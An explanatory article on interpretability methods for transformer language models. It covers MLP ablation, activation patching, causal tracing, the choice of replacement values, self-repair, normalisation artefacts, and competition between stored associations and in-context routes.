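# Removing MLPs and masking context to find a language model's alternative computational routes

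## What attention and MLPs do, and what it means to forbid one of them

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that might come next. It computes these scores through a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention sublayer and a small neural network called the feed-forward network or multilayer perceptron (MLP). To find out which part does which computation, researchers often delete an MLP's output, block attention to certain tokens, or train a model without one of these parts, and then measure what the model still predicts correctly.

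Disabling part of a model to learn what that part does resembles a lesion study in neuroscience and has the same weakness. If the model still answers correctly, the result doesn't show whether it was using another route all along or switched to one only after the part was disabled.

### One transformer block

At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each sublayer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it does no computation itself, but any later layer can read what an earlier layer wrote there.

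Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a block. In a simplified form of the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the block makes two additions:

$$m_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = m_i + \text{MLP}(m_i)$$

(Modern models also normalise the vector before each sublayer, which the equations leave out.)

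Look at what stands in the parentheses. Attention takes the vectors at every position up to $i$. The MLP takes the vector at position $i$ and nothing else. Inside the attention sublayer, several heads work in parallel. Each head compares a query computed at position $i$ with a key computed at every position $j$ up to $i$, converts the matches into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds up the vectors in those proportions:

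$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights determine where the head copies from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. The MLP multiplies $m_i$ by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix: $\text{MLP}(m_i) = g(m_i W_{in})W_{out}$. Unlike the head, it does not sum over positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, applies this network "to each position separately and identically".

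So information moves from one position to another only through attention. Without attention, a model's prediction after "Barack" can't depend on any earlier word. The model can learn that "Obama" often comes next, but not much more. Information still moves between positions in an attention-only model (a transformer without any MLPs), but Elhage and colleagues point out that its output scores become a linear function of the input tokens once the attention weights are held fixed. Removing the MLPs also removes about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical block, which for a vector of width $d$ has about $8d^2$ in its MLP and $4d^2$ in its attention.

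Some recent models combine ordinary attention layers with other layers that also carry information between positions. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as interleaving 18 linear-attention layers with 6 ordinary attention layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), an inventory of 59 documented releases, lists other such models, including Nemotron 3, which combines attention with a sequence mechanism called Mamba. If an experimenter blocks only the ordinary attention in such a model, information can still move between positions through the other layers.

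### Where "MLPs store, attention routes" came from

The difference between the sublayers suggests a stronger claim, that MLPs hold the knowledge a model learned in training while attention handles the context. This is the claim that removal experiments most often test, and its two halves come from separate papers.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the MLP as a kind of lookup table. Call each column of $W_{in}$ a key $k_u$ and each row of $W_{out}$ a value $v_u$. Then

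$$\text{MLP}(m) = \sum_u g(m \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

and the output is a sum of values, each weighted by how well the incoming vector matches its key. To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and retrieved the 25 training prefixes that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns. They found at least one for every key, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as a final word "substitutes". Keys higher up matched topics, such as television shows.

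The evidence on the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token matched the one that had followed the prefix that activated the key most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is still low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

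This study is correlational and did not test whether the model would fail without these memories. In the upper layers, what the MLP looks up also depends on attention. A key that matches "television shows" operates at a single position, so attention must already have moved information about the topic to that position.

The claim about attention goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who describe moving information as the fundamental action of an attention head. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because they had had much less success understanding MLPs. Only attention could handle the context in those models. The same attention weights also held something very like knowledge. One entry raised the score of "nes" after "K" if "Israel" had appeared earlier, as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. The link between the country and its parliament is a stored association,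 meaning that it comes from the weights and not from the prompt.

Later work nevertheless treated the claim that MLPs store knowledge as more settled. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) presents it as what most studies conclude, and *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still bases its hypothesis on the key-value account. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) are more careful. They write that attention weights also store associations, so MLPs tend to store them but are not the only place that does. They also note that the usual evidence comes from probing (reading information out of activations) and from editing facts in the weights. Both methods locate a function without removing it.

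### Routes, necessity and sufficiency

A route is a chain of components and token positions through which information can pass from the input to the prediction. Every sublayer adds to the same stream, so the number of routes grows quickly with the number of sublayers. For a model with two single-head attention layers, no MLPs and fixed attention weights, Ferrando and colleagues write the output as a sum of four terms, one for each route from the embedding to the scores: directly, through the first head, through the second, or through both in turn. Adding an MLP makes the sum harder to separate, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to everything that has accumulated at that position. One can still distinguish what attention contributes to the scores directly from what it contributes through the MLP.

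Experimenters have two basic tools, ablation and patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the input in question, such as zeros or an average, and the choice of value affects the result. Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which experimenters run the model on "The Louvre is in", save an MLP's output, and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris.

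A part is necessary if performance falls when the experimenter removes it and leaves the rest of the model free to respond. A part or route is sufficient if performance survives when only that part or route is left active. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests sufficiency by setting the output of every component outside the hypothesised circuit to zero.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is necessary, though each is sufficient. If the answer requires both heads, each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the first case for an idealised single-block model. With enough redundancy, patching any one of several components flips the decision,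 but ablating any one of them does not.

People who do patching use the word "sufficient" more loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one MLP neuron converts the pair into a higher score for "Prize". If we run the model on random words and patch in the neuron's output from the correct run, the model predicts "Prize" again, so they count the neuron as sufficient to restore the behaviour. But the patched value already depends on what the head copied. If we ablate the head and leave only the neuron open, the neuron never receives "Nobel".

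The case with two interchangeable heads causes the most trouble in practice. When performance survives the removal of one head, the experimenter still doesn't know which of the two the intact model was using. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports only a claim about how that particular edit changes a measured behaviour on the tested prompts, and does not establish that the ablated circuit is the only mechanism behind the behaviour.

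### Direct and total effect

How much a component matters also depends on whether the rest of the model is allowed to adjust to its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines a component's total effect as the change in the final score when we change the component's output and let everything after it recompute. The direct effect is the change in the score when we change the component's output but hold all other components at their original values.

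*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", measures a head's direct and total effects by replacing its output with an ablated one at different points in the run. For the direct effect, it runs the model normally, then subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the very end and adds the ablated output. For the total effect, it makes the same swap in the middle of the run, where later layers can respond to it.

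In an invented example, the correct next token has a score of 5.0, of which 1.0 comes from the embedding, 2.5 from attention and 1.5 from an MLP. A later layer contributes nothing to this score in the intact model. The experimenter then replaces the MLP's output with zeros.

| | Embedding | Attention | MLP | Later layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
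| MLP removed, later layer held fixed | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| MLP removed, later layer free to respond | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

The direct effect of removing the MLP is 3.5 − 5.0 = −1.5. The total effect is only 4.4 − 5.0 = −0.6, because the later layer recovered 0.9 of the lost 1.5, which researchers call self-repair. If the later layer had instead depended on the MLP's output and lowered the score by a further 0.5, the total effect would be −2.0, larger than the direct one.

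A token's probability depends on the scores of the other tokens as well as its own. If there is only one other token, with a score of 3.0 that the ablation doesn't change, the probability of the correct token is 0.88 in the intact model, 0.62 with the later layer held fixed, and 0.80 with the later layer free. Researchers usually report the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. The loss rises from 0.13 nats in the intact model to 0.47 with the later layer fixed and 0.22 with it free. Someone who looked only at the 0.22 figure would conclude that the MLP hardly mattered.

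Contributions add up like this only if the model's final normalisation stays fixed, so McGrath and colleagues hold it at its value from the intact run. They also point out that only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the prediction there. An MLP at the position of "Colosseum" has no direct effect on the prediction of the word after "in", however much the answer depends on it, because its output must pass through an attention head to reach the last position.

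### Induction heads

One attention route that comes up in many removal experiments is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". In an ordinary transformer, this takes two heads in different layers. The first writes information about the preceding token into each position. The second, at the final "cat", finds the position whose preceding token was also "cat" and copies the token there, "sat".

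Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. Stored associations can't help predict random tokens, so the test isolates the use of context.

Models also use their context through function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these with induction heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* In 12 models, accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token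 of a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split between the two measures.

### Forbidding a part after training, or from the start

Intervening on a trained model shows which routes it already has. The weights stay fixed, so any remaining performance must come from connections learned in training, though the intact model may not use them. If the restriction is applied during training instead, the model learns to work within it, which shows what routes it could have learned. The resulting model may work quite differently from an ordinary one.

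Olsson and colleagues did both kinds of experiment on induction heads. In small trained models, they removed heads one at a time. Removing induction heads greatly reduced how much the models benefited from earlier text, and in small attention-only models almost all of that benefit came from these heads.

For the other kind of experiment they changed the architecture before training. A one-layer transformer cannot normally form an induction head, since the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at every position with the key from the position before:

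$$k_j^{\text{new}} = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns $s$, a number between 0 and 1. This supplies the information about the preceding token that the first head would otherwise have to provide. One-layer models with the change did learn to predict later tokens better from earlier ones, which standard one-layer models barely do. The experimenters had opened a route here instead of closing one, but the inference is of the same kind. It concerns what training can build, and Olsson and colleagues caution that larger models may use other mechanisms as well.

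MLPs raise the same issue. Deleting one from a trained model removes its contribution and disrupts every later layer whose weights had adapted to its output. A model trained without MLPs has no such layers, so it could learn to predict well even if a model trained with MLPs collapses when they are deleted.

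## Replacing the output of an MLP in a trained model

To remove an MLP from a trained model, researchers usually leave its weights alone and overwrite its output while the model runs. Where the block would add $\text{MLP}(m_i)$ to the residual stream at position $i$, it adds a vector $a$ that the experimenter has chosen:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = m_i + a$$

Comparing the result with an ordinary run gives the MLP's total effect.

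The experimenter first chooses which layers and token positions to change. *PragWorld* (2025), which presents a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about conversations, sets one layer's MLP output to zero at every position, measures accuracy over the whole dataset, and repeats this for each layer. It builds on an earlier experiment that zeroed the MLPs of ten consecutive layers, but only at the position of the sentence's subject. The earlier experiment tests whether the model can do without MLP processing of one word in those layers, whereas *PragWorld* tests whether it can do without a given layer's MLP anywhere in the text.

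Studies differ in what they compare the ablated model with. *PragWorld* uses the correct answers, labeling a layer "useful" if accuracy falls without its MLP and "harmful" if accuracy rises. But accuracy stays the same if removing an MLP makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's. It uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

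### What to put in the MLP's place

Write $A(p)$ for the MLP's output on a prompt $p$, and $p'$ for another prompt drawn at random from the same dataset. Three common replacements are

$$a_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad a_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{p'}[A(p')], \qquad a_{\text{resample}} = A(p')$$

Mean ablation uses the average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the output from one random prompt. Li and Janson add a fourth, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage:

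$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_p\big[D\big(M(p),\, M(p; a)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(p)$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens, $M(p; a)$ is the distribution with $a$ in place of the MLP's output, and $D$ is the KL divergence. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed.

All four count as what they call total ablation, which requires the replacement to be statistically independent of the prompt. Resampling qualifies because the information in $A(p')$ is about a different prompt. Adding random noise to the MLP's output doesn't qualify, because part of the original value remains. Counterfactual ablation doesn't qualify either. It takes the value from an edited copy of the same prompt, such as one with "Alice" and "Bob" changed to "Charlie" and "David", and that copy still has the original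 sentence structure.

All four replacements remove the same information, but Li and Janson argue that the choice between them still matters. A replacement deletes what the component conveyed about the prompt, and it may also insert something false, which they call spoofing. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and a single component carries all the information about which input is present. Without that information, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both replacements delete the same information, so any loss above 0.69 nats comes from the false information.

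In less clear-cut cases of spoofing, the inserted value may contradict what the rest of the model has computed, so later layers receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

Optimal ablation keeps this extra damage as small as any constant replacement can. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best single constant. If zero, mean or resample ablation causes more loss than optimal ablation, the difference is therefore due to spoofing. Optimal ablation may still cause some spoofing, because there may be no value of $a$ that later layers treat as neutral.

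### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson measured the gaps in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each attention head and each MLP separately.

| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
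|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, spoofing caused about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The last column shows that zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so an experimenter who used zeros could misidentify which components are important. But only 12 of the 156 components were MLPs, so the medians mostly describe attention heads.

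Zero may also be a worse replacement value in GPT-2 than in some other models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because a component's resting state need not be zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 percent of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule, once with zeros and once with means. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were almost exactly zero, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which damages weights instead of outputs, also found that replacing weights with zero or with the overall mean of their matrix gave nearly the same results.

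*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared methods of ablating randomly chosen attention neurons, rather than MLP outputs, in four transformers. Resampling was the most destructive method in most tests. With half of these neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60 percent to 50 percent with means, 48 percent with zeros, and 18 to 27 percent with resampling. In RoBERTa, however, with 90 percent of the neurons ablated, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method.

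In Li and Janson's table, resampling does slightly less damage than replacing values with zeros. Their design and that of Pochinkov and colleagues differ enough to explain this. Li and Janson resampled one component at a time from other prompts for the same task. Pochinkov and colleagues resampled thousands of neurons together from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so the inserted values had little in common with the text the model was reading.

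Optimal ablation has its own drawback, because it can obscure whether a surviving route was already in use. Gradient descent picks the constant that lets the model do best, so the constant may bring in a mechanism that the intact model never used for the task. Li and Janson concede this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since a model with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. Self-repair weakens their argument, so the intact model may have been using a component even when optimal ablation does little damage.

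### Severing the MLPs from a restored state

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the input and then looked for internal states that would restore the right answer.

Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs. In the first, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves every activation. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. In the third, the experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, at one layer and position, and recomputes everything after it. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is called the indirect effect of that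 activation.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs this way raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

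These numbers show that a clean MLP output helps, but they don't show whether the restored stream needs the MLPs in order to help. To test that, Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs. They restored the clean stream at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as before, but held the MLP outputs at position $i$ at the values from the noisy run:

$$\text{IE}_{\text{severed}} = P(\text{answer} \mid x_i^{(\ell)} \text{ clean, MLPs at } i \text{ noisy}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy run})$$

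With the MLP outputs severed, any recovery has to go through attention or through MLPs at other positions. Restoring a low layer then produced no recovery, while restoring a higher layer produced almost as much as before. Severing the attention outputs instead produced no such gap between low and higher layers.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. A clean state in an early layer contains the subject's name, which leads to "Seattle" only if those MLPs can process it. By the later layers, the middle MLPs have already written the recalled facts into the residual stream, so freezing the remaining MLPs has little effect. Attention then copies the result to the last position.

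The pattern held on average, but not for every prompt. In a prompt about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" had little effect. The frozen outputs also conflict with the clean stream they are added to, so spoofing may account for some of the lost recovery.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the test in GPT-J, where restoring the earliest attention outputs at the subject's last token had a strong effect. Severing attention still didn't shift the curve, but severing the MLPs shifted it substantially. The paper infers that early attention probably combines the tokens of the subject's name, and that the MLPs recall the fact.

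The contrast with attention is harder to interpret in more recent models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) severed the layers with the most concentrated effects in four models and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | MLPs severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
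| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

Restoring early attention outputs in Qwen and DeepSeek had recovered a great deal, but this evidence suggests that attention hardly matters in those models. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the severed layers, so they tried a blunter intervention. They set the attention outputs to zero in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token, did the same separately for the MLPs, and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions fitted the subject. Blocking early attention now substantially reduced this count in Qwen and DeepSeek.

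They attribute the difference to the structure of the two sublayers. If one attention layer is blocked, another can still retrieve the same information, but an MLP processes each token separately and has no such alternative. That is plausible, but MLPs in other layers can compensate too, and zeroing five early layers is itself damaging. The result doesn't consistently follow model family either. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Still, a small loss after severing attention is weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

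### Removing the MLP at one position

Meng and colleagues severed MLPs at a single token because they had a hypothesis about where recall happens. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) also targeted specific positions. They compared two positions in a vision-language model, which receives an image as a series of tokens before the text, because they wanted to know whether the model goes wrong when it processes the object in the image or when it forms the answer.

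They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, on 3,500 questions from GQA, a dataset that marks the relevant objects in each image. The questions covered seven reasoning operations, such as selecting an object or reading off an attribute, with 500 for each. For each question they set the MLP output to zero in one layer at a time, either at the object's tokens or at the answer position. They recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell and kept the largest fall across the 36 layers. In a separate test they stopped the answer position from attending to the object's tokens.

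On attribute questions that the model had answered correctly, such as "What color is the cart?", zeroing the answer-position MLP lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.97 in the worst layer, which divides the probability by about seven. Blocking attention to the object lowered it by only 0.22. As a control, Gupta and colleagues also zeroed the MLP at 13 text positions before the answer. The drops at those 13 positions added up to 1.08, compared with 1.77 for the answer position alone.

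They were mainly interested in how right and wrong answers differ. For object selection, zeroing the MLP at the answer position caused a drop of 1.10 when the model had answered correctly and 1.44 when it hadn't, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. Attention knockout showed no significant difference (0.07 against 0.10). They therefore associate failures of object selection mainly with MLP computation.

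The location that mattered depended on the task and the model. On VSR, a dataset whose questions each need only one spatial judgment, MLP knockout at the object's tokens separated right from wrong answers in four of seven categories, while knockout at the answer position did so in none. In a second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer-position effect appeared again for attribute questions but not for object selection.

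The MLP and attention figures aren't directly comparable. Zeroing an MLP removes everything that sublayer adds at that position, while the attention knockout cuts only the direct link in one layer and, as Gupta and colleagues note, leaves indirect paths open. They also replaced the MLP outputs only with zeros, so an unknown part of the 1.97 may be due to spoofing.

### Damage that comes from the method

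Like a poor replacement value, normalisation can distort an ablation. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies whatever is left. If the divisor falls from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter. The model then seems to have repaired itself, even though no later component has changed its output.

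*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how ablating an attention head changes the final LayerNorm's divisor, using the 2 percent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. On average, this rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. In one small model, zeroing a head could increase the correct token's lead even though the head had been contributing to that lead.

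The usual control is to keep the normalisation divisor fixed, as McGrath and colleagues do, but the result no longer measures the effect of actually removing the component. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small, both with the divisor fixed and with it recomputed. The fixed-divisor estimate had an average error of 49 percent relative to the recomputed effect.

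Baroni and colleagues solved this by removing normalisation from the model. They replaced the varying divisor with a constant, which reduced the discrepancy to zero. Replacing every divisor at once broke the model, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned in between. To isolate the effect of the removal, they gave other copies the same amount of fine-tuning with normalisation left in. For GPT-2 XL, the loss was 2.51 nats without normalisation and 2.48 with it. They warn that the altered models only approximately resemble the originals, so findings from an altered model still need to be checked in the original.

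The first MLP is a special case. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers, attention and MLP together, from GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, but deleting the first was catastrophic. They infer that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding. This description fits Pythia's first MLP especially well, because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each block. The first MLP therefore receives only the current token's embedding, without context, and its output amounts to a second embedding of that token. Zeroing that output removes some of the information later layers use to identify the token, whatever the task. In GPT-2 the first MLP comes after attention and can use context, so the comparison with an embedding is looser.

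A simple control is to ablate the first MLP separately and leave it intact when removing several others. The same caution applies to the start-of-text token. Li and Janson leave its activations unchanged when they zero a component, because those activations are identical for every prompt and attention heads often read from that position when no other position matches strongly.

Removing many MLPs together makes the problem of unfamiliar inputs worse. Each later layer receives a stream with several expected contributions missing and passes the disturbance on in its own output. A collapse might mean that the MLPs held essential information, or only that the remaining layers were never trained on such inputs. Unfamiliar inputs can't be avoided altogether. Li and Janson point out that the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so almost any replacement creates a combination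 that never occurs naturally. This is a problem only if later layers respond differently to that combination.

One way to check is to remove an equal number of randomly chosen parts. When *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* replaced its selected units with their mean values, accuracy fell by 7.88 percent on average. Replacing random units in the same way lowered it by 5.82 percent, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar.

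Another option is to tune all the replacement constants together, so that they work with each other and with the rest of the model. Li and Janson did this when they cut most of the connections in GPT-2 small and kept 1,000. Their constants did 62 percent less damage than mean ablation and 88 percent less than resampling.

Training can also accustom a model to missing outputs. Dropout randomly zeroes activations during training, which lets later layers learn to treat a zero as carrying no information. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout is one reason why GPT-2, which was trained with it, withstands deletions better than Pythia. Dropout makes zero ablation a fairer measure of how much a model needs a given MLP, but it also pushes the model to need each MLP less, because it encourages the model to compute the same thing in several places.

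## What a model predicts once its MLPs are weakened or removed

Researchers usually remove parts of a model to see what gets worse, but in some experiments, weakening or deleting an MLP improves the model's answers. Random disruption rarely makes a model more accurate, so an improvement suggests that the MLP was competing with another route that already led to the right answer.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a small model in which they could follow this competition from the start of training. They define a distributional association, the simplest kind of stored association, as a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "in". In-context reasoning combines several tokens from the prompt to make a prediction.

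### The noisy recall task

The vocabulary has 65 ordinary tokens, each a text character from Shakespeare, and one noise token. One ordinary token acts as the trigger. For each sequence, Chen and colleagues draw a target token at random. Whenever the trigger appears, the next token is either the target or the noise token, each with probability 0.5. The other characters follow one another about as often as they do in Shakespeare. After 256 tokens the sequence ends on the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

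If the trigger is "q", the noise token is "#", and the target for this sequence is "k", the text contains "qk" in some places and "q#" in others. The target might be "m" in the next sequence, but the noise is still "#". The model can therefore store "# after q" in its weights, but not "k after q", which doesn't hold in every sequence. To predict "k", it has to look back at earlier occurrences of "q" and copy what followed, as an induction head does, while ignoring the "#".

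The model has two layers, each with attention and an MLP. After training, it gives the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which matches the data. When Chen and colleagues remove the second MLP, the probability of the target rises to about 0.98.

It is fairly clear that this model already used the surviving route when it was intact. It put about half its probability on the target, which no fixed association could have produced because the target changes with every sequence. Its second attention layer also attended to places where the target followed the trigger and largely ignored places where the noise followed it. The second MLP is the last sublayer before the scores, so no later sublayer could have compensated for its removal.

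Whether removing the second MLP improves the model depends on the test data. Chen and colleagues measure loss on clean data, where the target always follows the trigger. There, removing the MLP raises the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.98, which reduces the loss from 0.69 nats to 0.02. On data like the training data, half the correct answers are the noise token, which gets a probability of at most 0.02 without the MLP. The average loss there rises from 0.69 to at least 1.97 nats, so the MLP was helping the model minimize its training loss.

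### Why the MLP learns the noise first

Within about five training steps, the model predicted the noise token with a probability close to 1. It learned to copy the target only later. To explain this order, Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler model, in which one attention layer and one linear layer (standing in for the MLP) each add to the scores. All trainable weights start at zero. They calculate how a single gradient step changes the noise margin, meaning the noise token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Leaving out small terms, the two layers contribute

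$$\Delta_{\text{MLP}} \approx \eta_f\,\alpha, \qquad \Delta_{\text{attn}} \approx \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of noise, $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates of the linear layer and of the attention layer's value matrix.

The linear layer works only on the last position, which always holds the trigger. It therefore gets the same token in every sequence, and in a fraction $\alpha$ of them the same correct answer, so its updates add up. The attention layer initially averages evenly over the whole sequence. Any one token makes up only about $1/N$ of that average, so the update that links it to the noise is about $N$ times weaker. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $N = 65$ and equal learning rates, the margins have a ratio of 0.5 to 0.008.

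A higher learning rate for attention would make up for the weaker signal, but it would also amplify the random variation in the attention gradient, which arises because the mix of tokens differs from sequence to sequence. The number of training sequences needed before the signal stands out is proportional to $N$ for the value matrix but hardly depends on $N$ for the linear layer.

A second theorem describes what attention learns once the linear layer predicts the noise. Attention comes to favour positions just after a trigger, and among those, the ones that hold the target. One derivation of this preference assumes that the noise token is rarer than ordinary tokens, and Chen and colleagues point out that the result would reverse if it were more common.

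Both theorems concern single gradient steps in a simplified model. The first says that the MLP ends up storing the noise association because it learns it faster than attention does. Attention can store the association too, given enough data and a high enough learning rate.

### Truncating a matrix, and the model without MLPs

When an MLP stores only one association, an experimenter can remove that association by deleting the MLP. In a model without MLPs, the attention weights must store both the noise association and the copying mechanism, so removing one without the other requires a more precise method.

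Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, had introduced such a tool under the name LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0$$

When a vector passes through $W$, term $i$ measures how far the vector points along $u_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $v_i$. LASER keeps the terms with the largest singular values and discards the rest:

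$$W^{(r)} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad r = \lfloor \rho\, d \rfloor$$

The experimenter chooses the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction $\rho$ of terms to keep. Truncation weakens an MLP but does not ablate it in the sense used so far, because the MLP's output still depends on the prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained their two-layer model without MLPs and then truncated part of the value matrix in its first attention layer. Keeping 5 percent of the rank improved the predictions a little, though far less than dropping an MLP had in the models with MLPs, while keeping only 1 percent made the predictions much worse.

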